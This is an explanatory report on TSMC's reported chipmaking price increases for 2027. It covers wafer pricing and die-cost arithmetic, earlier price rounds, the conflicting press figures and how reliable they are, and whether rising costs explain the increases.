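# TSMC's planned price increases for 2027

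## How chipmaking is priced and what TSMC charged before 2027

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. It makes processors for Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and many other companies, which design the chips and sell them under their own names. In July 2026 Reuters, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC would raise its prices by up to 10% from the start of 2027. TSMC has not confirmed a figure, and as of early December 2026 the new prices had not taken effect. TSMC charges for each disc of silicon rather than each chip, so a price increase reaches the buyer of a phone or an AI server only after several steps.

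### Foundries and process nodes

TSMC is a foundry, which LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground* describes as a company that makes chips for other companies in large plants, or fabs. Foundries' customers are chip designers such as Nvidia, which owns no fabs. Chip design and manufacturing are separate businesses largely because fabs are so expensive. Tom's Hardware's 2025 article *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* estimated that one round of price increases might bring TSMC an extra $9 billion, which would not pay for even one new fab of the latest kind. Few chip designers have enough orders of their own to finance such a fab or keep it busy.

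TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, on sales of nearly $40.2 billion, according to *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), a ranking by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC's share was 70.2% a year earlier, as LaPedus notes.

Foundries sort their work by process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 28nm, 7nm and 3nm. The number once corresponded to a dimension on the chip but is now only a label. A smaller number means a newer process, more transistors in a given area and a more expensive wafer. Each name covers a family of variants. TSMC's 4nm process is a refinement of its 5nm one, and the company reports the two together under 5nm. Its 5nm figures therefore include Nvidia's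 AI accelerators (the chip packages that train and run AI models), which, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturing*, still used the 4nm variant when TSMC reported its results for the end of 2025.

TSMC's results announcement for the third quarter of 2026 defines "advanced technologies" as 7nm and anything more advanced, according to 杨's *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%* (2026). Every older process is mature, including 12nm, 16nm and 28nm. Journalists use "mature" more loosely. For example, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) groups 6nm and 7nm with the mature nodes. TSMC's usage is more useful here because its revenue figures and reported price plans both follow it. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, a newsletter report from June 2026, found that TSMC had told clients to expect increases on 7nm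 and everything more advanced.

*台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) breaks down TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The 2nm node brought in 8% of wafer revenue, 3nm 33%, 5nm 28% and 7nm 10%. Together, these advanced nodes made up 79%, and the mature nodes made up the other 21%. By product type, high-performance computing (HPC) accounted for 68% of revenue, smartphones for 21%, and cars and internet-connected devices for 4% each.

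The HPC figure covers more than AI. According to heise online, TSMC includes every processor, graphics chip and accelerator from the notebook class upwards, so laptop and games-console chips count as well as Nvidia's. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), published in January, put HPC at 57% of revenue and smartphones at 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Within a year, the HPC share rose by eleven points and the smartphone share fell by nine. North American companies supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

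### From the wafer to the working die

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across for all advanced nodes. Over some months a fab builds up the same circuit many times across its surface, and then a saw cuts the disc into separate rectangles. Each rectangle is a die. Some dies do not work, because a speck of dust or a flaw in one layer has spoiled them, and the share that do work is the yield. A foundry as a rule charges for the wafer, so the buyer pays for the bad dies along with the good:

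**cost of a working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)**

To count the dies, engineers commonly use an approximation, in which *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* the area of one die:

**dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)**

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die, which is how many dies would fit if rectangles could tile a circle perfectly. The second term is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, and it removes the dies that would hang over the edge.

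A die of 800 square millimetres is about the size of the processor dies in big AI accelerators, and close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For this die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula's first term is 88.4 and its second is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. For a die of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, the terms are 706.9 and 66.6, which leaves 640. The large die has eight times the area, but a wafer holds only a tenth as many because big rectangles waste more of the rim. Real counts are a little lower, since the formula leaves out the width of the saw cuts.

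Yield widens the cost gap between small and large dies, because a large die is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model, flaws fall at random and any one in a die ruins it, so yield = e^(−*DS*), where *D* is the number of flaws per unit of area and *S* is the die's area. If we assume, for illustration, one flaw per ten square centimetres, the yield is 90% for the small die and 45% for the large one. On a $20,000 wafer, a working small die then costs about $35 and a working large die about $700, or twenty times as much for eight times the silicon. Chip designers recover some of this loss by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

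The wafer price is the whole numerator of the fraction, so a 10% rise in it adds 10% to the cost of any die whose size and yield stay the same. That is $3.50 on the small die in the example and $70 on the large one. The die is only part of the cost of a finished product, which also needs packaging, testing and, in an accelerator, a lot of memory.

### Private quotes, margins and pass-through

TSMC publishes no price list and quotes each customer separately. When Culpium asked about the 2026 increases, the company said that it does not comment on pricing, but that its pricing strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic." SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise prices for 2nm process, demand soars with AI growth* (2025) reported that the increase on 2nm wafers depended on the customer's order volume and contract terms. The kind of chip and the customer's other business with TSMC can also matter. Under the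 plan that Tom's Hardware described in 2025, customers who bought wafers on both old and new nodes might get better terms, because their orders would help keep TSMC's older fabs full. Those who wanted only the newest nodes would pay the whole increase. The same article put the price of chips from TSMC's Arizona fab about 15% above that of chips from Taiwan.

Each year, customers tell TSMC how much capacity they will want, TSMC quotes prices, and the new prices take effect in January. For 2026, the notices reportedly went out in September 2025. For 2027, according to Reuters, the talks began in June 2026 and ended in July. The agreed volume works as a commitment on both sides, so customers can count on their wafers and TSMC can plan its fabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25 percent* reports that the 2027 plan adds a surcharge to orders for HPC chips above that volume.

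TSMC's control over capacity also gives it leverage over customers. AleksandarK's *TSMC to Raise Wafer Prices by 10% in 2025, Customers Seemingly Agree* relayed a Morgan Stanley note on the 2025 talks. According to the note, TSMC was warning customers of possible shortages on its newest nodes to get them to secure their allocations early, and a customer who failed to "appreciate" TSMC's value might not get its allocation.

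Any single percentage reported in the press is therefore hard to interpret, because it may be an average, an opening offer, or what one customer heard. In 2026, Culpium got conflicting figures from several TSMC clients and took this as a sign that the increases differed between clients, nodes and products.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so about $34 of every $100 in sales went to manufacturing. If TSMC raised its prices by 5% and its costs stayed the same, the margin would rise to 68%.

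Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller recovers by raising its own price. If a chip designer pays $300 for a die and sells the chip for $1,200, with no other costs, a 10% rise in the wafer price adds $30 to the cost of each chip. Pass-through is 50% if the designer raises its price by $15 and 100% if it raises it by $30, which is only 2.5% more for its customer. To keep its gross margin at 75%, though, the designer has to add $120, four times the extra cost. How much a company adds depends on its rivals and on how badly its customers want the chip, so the formula for the cost of a die doesn't help predict it.

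### What a wafer costs

Since the quotes are private, every published wafer price is an estimate. A table in the 2025 Tom's Hardware article and the Morgan Stanley note that AleksandarK relayed together cover most of the range. The Tom's Hardware article labels its prices "rumored" and names no source for them.

| Node | Estimated price per wafer | Date attached to the estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
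| 28nm | $3,000 | 2014 | Tom's Hardware |
| 7nm | $10,000 | 2018 | Tom's Hardware |
| 5nm | $16,000 | 2020 | Tom's Hardware |
| 4nm (5nm family) | $18,000, rising to about $20,000 | increase planned for 2025 | AleksandarK, from Morgan Stanley |
| 3nm | $18,000–20,000 | second half of 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| 3nm | $20,000 or more | shortly before 2025 | AleksandarK, from Morgan Stanley |
| 2nm | $30,000 | second half of 2025 | Tom's Hardware |

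The $3,000 figure for a 28nm wafer dates from 2014, and TSMC's prices have changed several times since, so it is no guide to a 2026 quote. The 2nm figure is the least certain. At $30,000, a 2nm wafer would cost 50% more than a 3nm wafer at $20,000. But in November 2025, TrendForce mentioned speculation that TSMC would charge only 10% to 20% more for 2nm than for 3nm, or $22,000 to $24,000. No public information settles which estimate is closer.

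TSMC's shipment volumes allow a rough check on the rumored prices for mature nodes. The company shipped 3.96 million wafers (in 300 mm equivalents) in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report*, and its net income and net margin imply revenue of about $33.8 billion. Culpium estimates that around 15% of revenue does not come from wafers, which leaves about $28.7 billion in wafer sales. The 3nm and 5nm nodes together supplied 63% of that, and 7nm supplied 14%. At $20,000 a wafer for 3nm and 5nm and $10,000 for 7nm, those sales amount to 1.3 million wafers. The remaining 2.65 million wafers, all on mature nodes, then brought in $6.6 billion, or about $2,500 each. This is within the range of rumored prices for old nodes in the Tom's Hardware table, which run from $2,000 for 90nm to $3,000 for 28nm.

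This is a weak test, because the calculated price of a mature wafer would still have been between roughly $2,300 and $2,800 if the advanced prices had been a fifth lower or higher. The estimates are probably about the right size, but they are not precise enough to reveal a price rise of 5%. The calculation also implies that mature nodes make up about two thirds of the wafers TSMC ships, but less than a quarter of its wafer revenue.

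### The price rounds from 2021 to 2026

TSMC's current run of price increases began during the pandemic chip shortage. In August 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC would charge about 10% more for its most advanced chips and about 20% more for older ones, which carmakers and others were struggling to get. In May 2022, Nikkei reported that TSMC would raise prices again in January 2023, by a single-digit percentage.

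Customers' actual price increases seem to have been smaller than the two headline increases combined. Morgan Stanley estimated that the 2025 increase on 4nm wafers, to about $20,000, would leave some clients paying 25% more than in early 2021 and 11% more than after the previous rise. By those percentages, these clients paid about $16,000 in early 2021, which matches the Tom's Hardware figure for 5nm, and about $18,000 just before the 2025 increase. Their prices therefore rose about 12.5% over those four years, not much more than the 10% reported for 2021 alone.

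The 2025 round of price increases fell mainly on AI and HPC customers. AleksandarK reported increases of up to 10% on 4nm and 5nm, and a 4% rise in the average selling price of 3nm wafers. Talks with big phone makers such as Apple were more difficult. TSMC would probably not raise prices on mature nodes like 16nm, because it had spare capacity there.

Reports of TSMC's price increases for 2026 disagreed, and the figures fell as January approached. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes when TSMC's latest results were for the second quarter of 2025, reported increases of 5% to 10% on the 3nm, 4nm and 5nm nodes, with 5% for smartphone processors, 7% for computer processors and 10% for large AI and HPC chips. In early November, TrendForce collected newer reports from the Taiwanese press. One put the average increase at 3% to 5% on nodes from 5nm to 2nm, while another, citing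 institutional investors, gave a range of 3% to 10%. By the end of December, SemiMedia was reporting a 3% increase for the 3nm node, effective 1 January 2026. Some of the spread may come from comparing averages with the top of a range. But a 3% increase on 3nm contradicts the earlier minimum of 5% on that node, so at least one of these reports was wrong or out of date by the time the prices took effect.

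Unlike earlier rounds, the 2026 round reportedly covered several years, with TSMC telling customers to expect a price increase every year from 2026 to 2029. Four increases of 3% compound to 12.6%, and four of 5% to 21.6%, which fits the "double-digit cumulative gains" that TrendForce reported, citing the newspaper Commercial Times. Customers therefore had reason to expect an increase in 2027 well before the larger figures for that year appeared.

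Maruccia's TechSpot article, *TSMC is hiking prices on its most advanced manufacturing nodes*, concerns the January 2026 increases and is not evidence for the size or causes of the 2027 ones. It is sometimes dated August 2026 and cited as evidence about the 2027 plan, but Maruccia describes increases "starting in January 2026" as still to come and refers to notices that customers received in September, which can only mean September 2025. He reports increases of 3% or 4% on average and as much as 10% on the newest nodes, and attributes them to "rising production costs and sustained global demand for leading-edge chips".

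TSMC may have raised prices again between January 2026 and 2027. In June 2026, Culpium reported that TSMC's sales staff had been told early in the year to find ways to charge more, after their managers saw memory-chip makers raise prices steeply. Some buyers of advanced nodes had already begun to face increases, apparently of 5% to 10%, and TSMC had told others to include the higher cost in their purchase orders. For these customers, any increase in January 2027 would follow two in 2026.

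## What was reported about TSMC's 2027 prices

The current run of reports about 2027 prices began in May 2026 with a story in Commercial Times, a Taiwanese financial newspaper, which TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed. The newspaper's unnamed sources expected TSMC to charge up to 15% more for 3nm wafers in the second half of 2026, and possibly another 5% to 10% in 2027. Over the next six months, journalists published figures for 2027 ranging from 3% to "more than 20%". Some of these reports contradict each other, while others concern different nodes, kinds of order, or foundries other than TSMC.

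### From 3nm to the rest of TSMC's range

Commercial Times attributed the 3nm increase to a shortage. Phone processors used to make up most 3nm demand, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were now moving AI chips onto the same node. TSMC had raised its monthly 3nm capacity from about 130,000 wafers in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, but customers were still waiting for supply. On 12 June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) repeated the 15% figure, via the Chinese site Icsmart, but left out the forecast for 2027.

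At TSMC's shareholders' meeting on 4 June, chief executive C.C. Wei said that he "would like to" raise prices. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang told the BBC the same day that he did not rule out an increase. Culpium cited both remarks on 23 June, when it reported that the increases would cover every advanced node, not only 3nm as earlier reports had said. The 3nm node had supplied 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter and the advanced nodes together 75%, so the increases would affect three times as much of the business as customers had feared. Some clients were surprised that 7nm was included, and some suspected that older nodes would follow. The newsletter estimated its range of 5% to 10% from conflicting figures given by several clients.

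Further reports soon supported the suspicion about older nodes. On 13 July, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026) relayed a report from another Taiwanese paper, Economic Daily News. Several chip designers had told the paper that TSMC had notified them of higher prices on mature nodes from January 2027. The increase would be TSMC's first on those nodes in more than three years. The designers expected it to be a single-digit percentage that varied by customer and product, with final prices to come in the fourth quarter. Two days later, TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) carried the same news, again through Icsmart.

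### The Nikkei Asia report

Nikkei Asia reported the 2027 prices in an exclusive on 21 July, and most later coverage is based on it. According to Reuters' summary of the report, TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10%, depending on the customer and the product, and its prices for 12nm, 16nm and 28nm by up to 10%. The new prices would apply from the start of 2027, after talks that ended in July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* reports that the 5% to 10% increase applies to nodes of 7nm and below, and that TSMC chose to wait until January to give customers such as Apple, AMD and Nvidia time to adjust their own prices.

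Nikkei also reported a surcharge that none of the earlier stories had mentioned. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), customers that order more HPC chips than they committed to would pay an extra 10% to 15% on the excess, on top of the base increase. HPC made up 66% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026, so the surcharge could affect its largest customers.

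Accounts differ on the threshold above which the surcharge applies. TrendForce puts it at a client's commitments, while TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* puts it at the client's original projections. If a chip designer forecasts that it will need 12,000 wafers but commits to only 10,000, it pays the surcharge from wafer 10,001 under TrendForce's wording and from wafer 12,001 under TechSpot's. TechSpot also doesn't limit the surcharge to HPC chips, though the other accounts do.

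The Nikkei report differs from the earlier ones on timing. Culpium's sources had already seen increases take effect in 2026, and Commercial Times expected one on 3nm in the second half of that year, but Nikkei reported that TSMC was holding its increases until 2027. These reports could both be true if TSMC had raised prices early for a few customers and was saving the general increase for January. TSMC's financial results don't show whether it had already raised prices. Its gross margin fell from about 68% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third, but TSMC had warned that starting 2nm production would lower the margin by three or four points in the second half, which is enough to hide the effect of a modest price rise.

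The price that buyers pay for 3nm wafers will differ considerably depending on which account is right. If TSMC followed its 3% increase of January 2026 with the full 15% later that year and adds 10% in January 2027, a wafer will cost 30% more than at the end of 2025. If TSMC made no second increase in 2026 and raises prices by only 3% in 2027, the low end of a range that DigiTimes published in September, the total increase will be 6%.

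### Where the 25% comes from

Nikkei's sources gave no figure of 25%. Tom's Hardware arrived at "around 25%" by adding the largest base increase to the largest surcharge, and presented it as what some services would cost "if the report is accurate". On a wafer that costs $20,000 in 2026, the sum works out like this:

**10% + 15% = 25%, or $25,000 a wafer**

If TSMC applies the surcharge to the new price instead of the old one, the two percentages compound:

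**1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265, or $25,300 a wafer**

The smallest increases in Nikkei's ranges, 5% and 10%, come to 15% when added and 15.5% when compounded, which would bring the price to about $23,000 a wafer. A customer would therefore pay between 15% and 26.5% more only for wafers beyond its agreed volume. If it agreed to 10,000 wafers and ordered 12,000, then at the highest rates, added together, it would pay 10% more for the first 10,000 and 25% more for the other 2,000, an average increase of 12.5%.

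The 25% figure was soon applied to the total cost of chips instead of the price of wafers. The day after the Nikkei report, *台積電2027年晶片代工將漲價 最高10%衝擊電子產品售價* (何, 2026) cited the website Tech Times for a rise of nearly 25% in the total cost of some high-end AI chips. The article still tied the surcharge to HPC orders above the agreed volume, but this is a much bigger claim than a 25% rise in the price of some wafers, because the wafer is only one part of what an accelerator costs. The Commercial Times forecast doesn't support the claim, even though 15% on 3nm in 2026 followed by 10% in 2027 happens to compound to 26.5%. That forecast described two successive increases on one node, with no surcharge for extra volume.

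### A lower figure in September

On 24 September, the trade paper DigiTimes published a lower range. Its supply-chain sources said that TSMC had settled on increases of about 3% to 6% from January 2027, according to 黃 (2026) in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*. Increases for the 2nm and 3nm nodes would be at the upper end, and TSMC would negotiate prices for mature and specialised processes case by case. 财联社's *市场传闻：台积电2027年1月晶圆代工价格再涨3%-6%* (2026) gives the same figures alongside July's "up to 10%" without resolving the difference.

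According to both accounts, the increase applies to the "wafer out" price, meaning the price of finished wafers as they leave the fab. Wafers take months to make, so a customer could pay the new price in January for wafers that TSMC started in the autumn.

DigiTimes' range overlaps with Nikkei's only between 5% and 6%. DigiTimes may have given an overall figure for TSMC's prices, while Nikkei gave the range of quotes to individual customers. Or the figure may have come down during the talks, as it did a year earlier, when reports for 3nm started at 5% to 10% and ended at 3%. DigiTimes' range is also close to the 3% to 5% a year that TSMC had reportedly told customers to expect until 2029. But DigiTimes published the figure that proved too high for 2026, so its report alone is not enough to dismiss Nikkei's range.

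Two investment banks' forecasts are closer to Nikkei's figures. Nomura estimated increases of 5% to 10% on the 2nm, 3nm and 5nm nodes, according to TrendForce's article of 13 July. J.P. Morgan expected 8% to 10% on advanced nodes, according to a Barron's report that TrendForce relayed after the Nikkei report. Both figures are analysts' estimates, and neither bank claimed to have seen a price quote.

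### Higher figures in November

The largest increases were reported on November 17, when 黃 (2026) wrote in *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成* that foundries were notifying Taiwanese chip designers of price increases of 10% to more than 20% for 2027. The designers said that all the foundries they worked with, including TSMC, would charge more. Some called the increases far larger than any before, and 黃 notes that the range is well above Nikkei's.

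TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* followed on 20 November, linking to a Commercial Times story. The TechSpot article relays a report that TSMC has tightened its credit terms and a TrendForce forecast that foundry prices in general will rise by 5% to 20% in 2027. TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, which foundries still use for many older kinds of chip. It expects increases on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers to vary by node.

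These reports would contradict Nikkei only if TSMC's own notices were above 10%, and neither article gives a figure for TSMC alone. Taiwanese designers also buy from UMC, PSMC and Vanguard, which had raised their mature-node prices several times before TSMC sent its July notices. If TSMC asked for 10% and a smaller foundry for 20%, the November range and Nikkei's would both be correct. Wafer size may also explain the difference, since the three mature nodes Nikkei named all run on 12-inch wafers, while TrendForce expects the sharpest increases on 8-inch ones.

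Nikkei's sources said that the talks ended in July, but Economic Daily News had reported that TSMC would not set its mature-node prices until the fourth quarter. If Economic Daily News was right, the November notices may include TSMC's final prices, and Nikkei's 10% ceiling for mature nodes may be out of date. This matters much less for advanced nodes, because the two November articles contain no new figure for them.

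TrendForce had given the same 5% to 20% range in January 2026, in *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026), but for the increases that foundries were then considering on 8-inch wafers in 2026. Much of that increase had happened by the end of June. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) found that prices rose by an average of 5% to 15% between the first and second quarters, in a passage mostly about 8-inch fabs, and that foundries were preparing another round. For 12-inch mature nodes, it found that increases of 5% to 10% were starting to appear on the processes in shortest supply. Many customers were trying to postpone the increases planned for the second half of 2026, but TrendForce thought that further increases in 2027 would be hard to avoid.

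The November articles appear to be the latest news of the 2027 prices as of early December 2026.

### How far the figures can be relied on

Dozens of articles about the 2027 prices are based on about half a dozen original reports: two from Commercial Times and one each from Culpium, Economic Daily News, Nikkei Asia and DigiTimes. For instance, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* repeats Culpium's report and adds some background on TSMC's revenue, but no new source for the increase. *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency 中央社, attributes its figures to Nikkei's sources. TrendForce's news desk works separately from its research team. Its news articles on the 3nm, mature-node and Nikkei reports summarize the press, while the forecasts of 5% to 20% come from TrendForce's own research.

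None of the original reports names a source for its figures. Many of the sources seem to be customers or suppliers of TSMC, who would know what they had heard in their own negotiations but not what TSMC had quoted to others. Some also stand to benefit from reports of large increases. The Taiwanese designers who described the November notices were trying to agree higher prices with their own customers before April, and a headline about 20% increases could help them do that.

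TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied the reported increases. When Reuters asked about the Nikkei report in July, a spokesperson repeated the "strategic, not opportunistic" answer it had given Culpium in June, along with a promise to keep working closely with customers and "sell our value to them". TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* took this as a refusal to confirm or refute the report. Culpium had read the answer as "a tacit admission", which seems too strong, since TSMC gave the same answer to two reports that disagree about when the increases begin. According to 何's article, the spokesperson also said that prices are meant to reflect real costs, but the statement as Reuters and Culpium quote it contains nothing about costs.

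Wei's public remarks are better evidence, though only of the direction of prices. On the July earnings call, he joked that he was jealous of the 86% gross margin at memory companies, then ruled out copying their sudden price increases. He said customers could not survive a price four or five times higher. Wei probably intends to charge more, but his remarks are as consistent with a 3% increase as with a 10% one.

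The reports make an increase in January 2027 very likely, on both mature and advanced nodes, because separate outlets reported it over several months and Wei had said he would like one. The size is much less certain. For advanced nodes, Nikkei's 5% to 10% has the most support, from Culpium's clients and the two banks, but DigiTimes' range of 3% to 6% is more recent. If DigiTimes is right, any cost worked out from Nikkei's base increase should be 40% smaller. The surcharge is the least supported of Nikkei's figures, because every account of it goes back to Nikkei's report.

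| Reported increase | What it applies to | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 3nm, second half of 2026 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce | Unconfirmed; conflicts with Nikkei on timing |
| 5–10% | 7nm and newer, with some increases already in 2026 | Culpium | Estimate from clients' conflicting figures |
| Single digit | Mature nodes, from January 2027 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | Unnamed chip designers; final prices due in the fourth quarter |
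| 5–10% | Advanced nodes, base increase from the start of 2027 | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters and Tom's Hardware | Best supported, but unconfirmed |
| A further 10–15% | HPC orders above the agreed volume | Nikkei Asia, via TrendForce | Rests on Nikkei alone |
| Up to 10% | 12nm, 16nm and 28nm | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters | Fits the July notices; November's may have replaced it |
| About 25% | HPC orders above the agreed volume | Tom's Hardware | Sum of Nikkei's two maximums, not a separate leak |
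| 5–10% | 2nm, 3nm and 5nm in 2027 | Nomura, via TrendForce | Bank forecast |
| 8–10% | Advanced nodes in 2027 | J.P. Morgan, via TrendForce | Bank forecast |
| 3–6% | TSMC's prices from January 2027, highest on 2nm and 3nm | DigiTimes, via 财联社 | Newer than Nikkei's figures and in conflict with them |
| 10% to over 20% | Several foundries' prices to Taiwanese chip designers in 2027 | 黃 and TechSpot | TSMC's part unknown |
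| 5–20% | Foundry prices in general in 2027 | TrendForce, via TechSpot | Market forecast, not a TSMC quote |

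## Whether rising costs explain the increases

TSMC's costs are rising, which is the usual explanation for the 2027 increases, but its gross margin also rose by almost seven percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when it was already paying most of those costs. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) lists expensive materials, expensive manufacturing equipment and the construction of fabs abroad, and concludes that these "have forced TSMC's hand". Electricity also adds to TSMC's costs, as does the start of 2nm production, because any new process loses money or earns little at first.

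### Materials, power and equipment

Sohail gives no figures for materials or power, and TSMC's executives gave none in July, according to the transcript in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But TSMC's gross margin limits how much these costs can matter. With a margin of 66.4%, TSMC spends $33.60 to make chips that it sells for $100. If a fifth of that spending went on materials and power, a 10% rise in the price of both would cost TSMC 67 cents, or about 0.7 points of margin.

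On the July call, an analyst asked why the 2026 capital budget had grown from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion. Wei said growing demand was the most important reason and inflation the second: "Now we buy the tools with inflation price." Earlier in the call, when another analyst asked whether toolmakers' prices were behind the higher spending, Wei had said it was "all AI related". The midpoint of the budget rose by 15%. If inflation accounted for half of that, which is generous given that Wei ranked it second, TSMC was paying about 7.5% more for its tools than it had planned in January.

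Higher equipment prices raise the cost of a wafer only slowly, because companies spread the price of a machine over its working life, a practice called depreciation. For most of TSMC's equipment, that life is about five years. A $100 million machine adds nothing to manufacturing costs until it goes into use, and then adds $20 million a year. If depreciation makes up half of TSMC's manufacturing costs, and a third of its equipment carries the higher price, a 7.5% rise in equipment prices adds about 40 cents to the cost of making $100 worth of chips.

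The shares in these two estimates are assumptions. Based on both estimates, materials, power and equipment might together take about one percentage point off TSMC's margin, or two if the true shares are double those assumed.

### 2nm production and overseas fabs

TSMC publishes estimates of the margin dilution from its two best-known cost problems. Margin dilution is the number of points of gross margin it loses because some processes or fabs cost more per wafer than the rest. A new process causes dilution because the fab is depreciating a full set of machines while still selling few wafers. The 2nm process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and supplied 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. In July, Huang expected it to dilute gross margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year.

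By a rough calculation, TSMC for now earns a gross margin of about 32% on 2nm, compared with about 69% on everything else it sells. This assumes that 2nm brought in 8% of revenue and lowered the company's gross margin by three points to 66.4%.

In April, TSMC estimated that 2nm would lower its full-year margin by 2 to 3 percentage points, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The July estimate of 3 to 4 points covers only the second half, which should bring in about 57% of 2026 revenue, so it is equivalent to about two points over the full year.

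The dilution should also fade. TSMC began making 3nm chips in volume in late 2022 and expected 3nm to approach its average margin in 2026, according to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 earnings call. TSMC also considers 2nm structurally more profitable than 3nm, according to StatementDog's transcript of the same call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

The effect of 2nm on the margin in 2027 is harder to predict. *台积电法说会*, 张's record of the October 2026 earnings call, says TSMC expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double that year. A larger share of low-margin wafers would dilute the margin further, but each wafer should also become cheaper to make. If 2nm's share of revenue doubled to 16% and the gap between its margin and that of TSMC's other work halved, the dilution would stay at three points, and 2nm would give TSMC no new reason to raise prices.

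Overseas fabs will be a problem for longer. According to the headline of another Wccftech story that Sohail links to, TSMC's finance chief admitted that American fabs cost four to five times more than Taiwanese ones. When Huang used that ratio in January 2023, he was talking about buildings and facilities. Most of a fab's cost is machines, which cost roughly the same anywhere, so the gap for a whole fab is much smaller.

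In July, Huang repeated a forecast that overseas fabs would dilute the margin by 2 to 3 points in their early years and by 3 to 4 points later. By October, he had lowered the estimate for 2026 to nearly 2 points because TSMC had grown and cut its costs. He still expected 3 to 4 points within the next few years, as more American fabs start production. That leaves another 1 to 2 points of dilution, probably only some of it in 2027. Arizona's second fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and Japan's second fab in 2028.

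TSMC already charges more for wafers from Arizona. It calculates its margin from actual revenue, which includes those higher prices, so its margin dilution figures measure the part of the extra cost that the higher prices don't cover.

### Paying for the expansion

张 reports that TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, when four or five would be normal. By the end of September, it had spent $40.6 billion of its 2026 budget. In July, Wei added $100 billion to the company's planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. He gave no timetable and said the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 spending average $75 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

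TSMC's sales have grown as quickly as its capital spending, so these sums may not require higher prices. Its results for the first three quarters of 2026 and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $176 billion in revenue, and a $62 billion budget is 35% of that. If sales stayed at the fourth-quarter rate throughout 2027, they would total $213 billion. A budget of $75 billion would again be 35% of sales, and UBS's $90 billion would be 42%. If spending stays at the same share of sales, depreciation eventually will too, and the margin won't fall as a result.

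TSMC isn't short of cash either. In the third quarter, its operations brought in about NT$920 billion, or $29 billion, and it spent $13.8 billion on fabs and equipment. At that rate, operations would bring in $115 billion a year, enough to cover the spending UBS forecasts and annual dividends of about $20 billion. The company also had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

A stronger argument for raising prices is that the expansion is risky. TSMC has to build fabs years before it knows how many chips its customers will buy, and it has to record depreciation even when a fab is idle. In July, Wei said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then. Higher prices now might compensate TSMC for that risk. If half of its manufacturing costs are fixed, a 20% fall in the number of wafers it sells would reduce a margin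 of 66.4% to about 62%. After several more years of heavy spending, the same fall would reduce the margin by more.

### The price rise that offsets dilution

To compare dilution with the reported increases, it helps to work out how much TSMC would have to charge to cancel it. Suppose that TSMC sells a wafer for 1 and earns a gross margin of *m*. The wafer then costs 1 − *m* to make. Dilution of *d* raises the cost to 1 − *m* + *d*. If TSMC raises its price by a fraction *p*, the margin becomes:

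**new margin = 1 − (1 − m + d) / (1 + p)**

The new margin equals the old one, *m*, when:

**p = d / (1 − m)**

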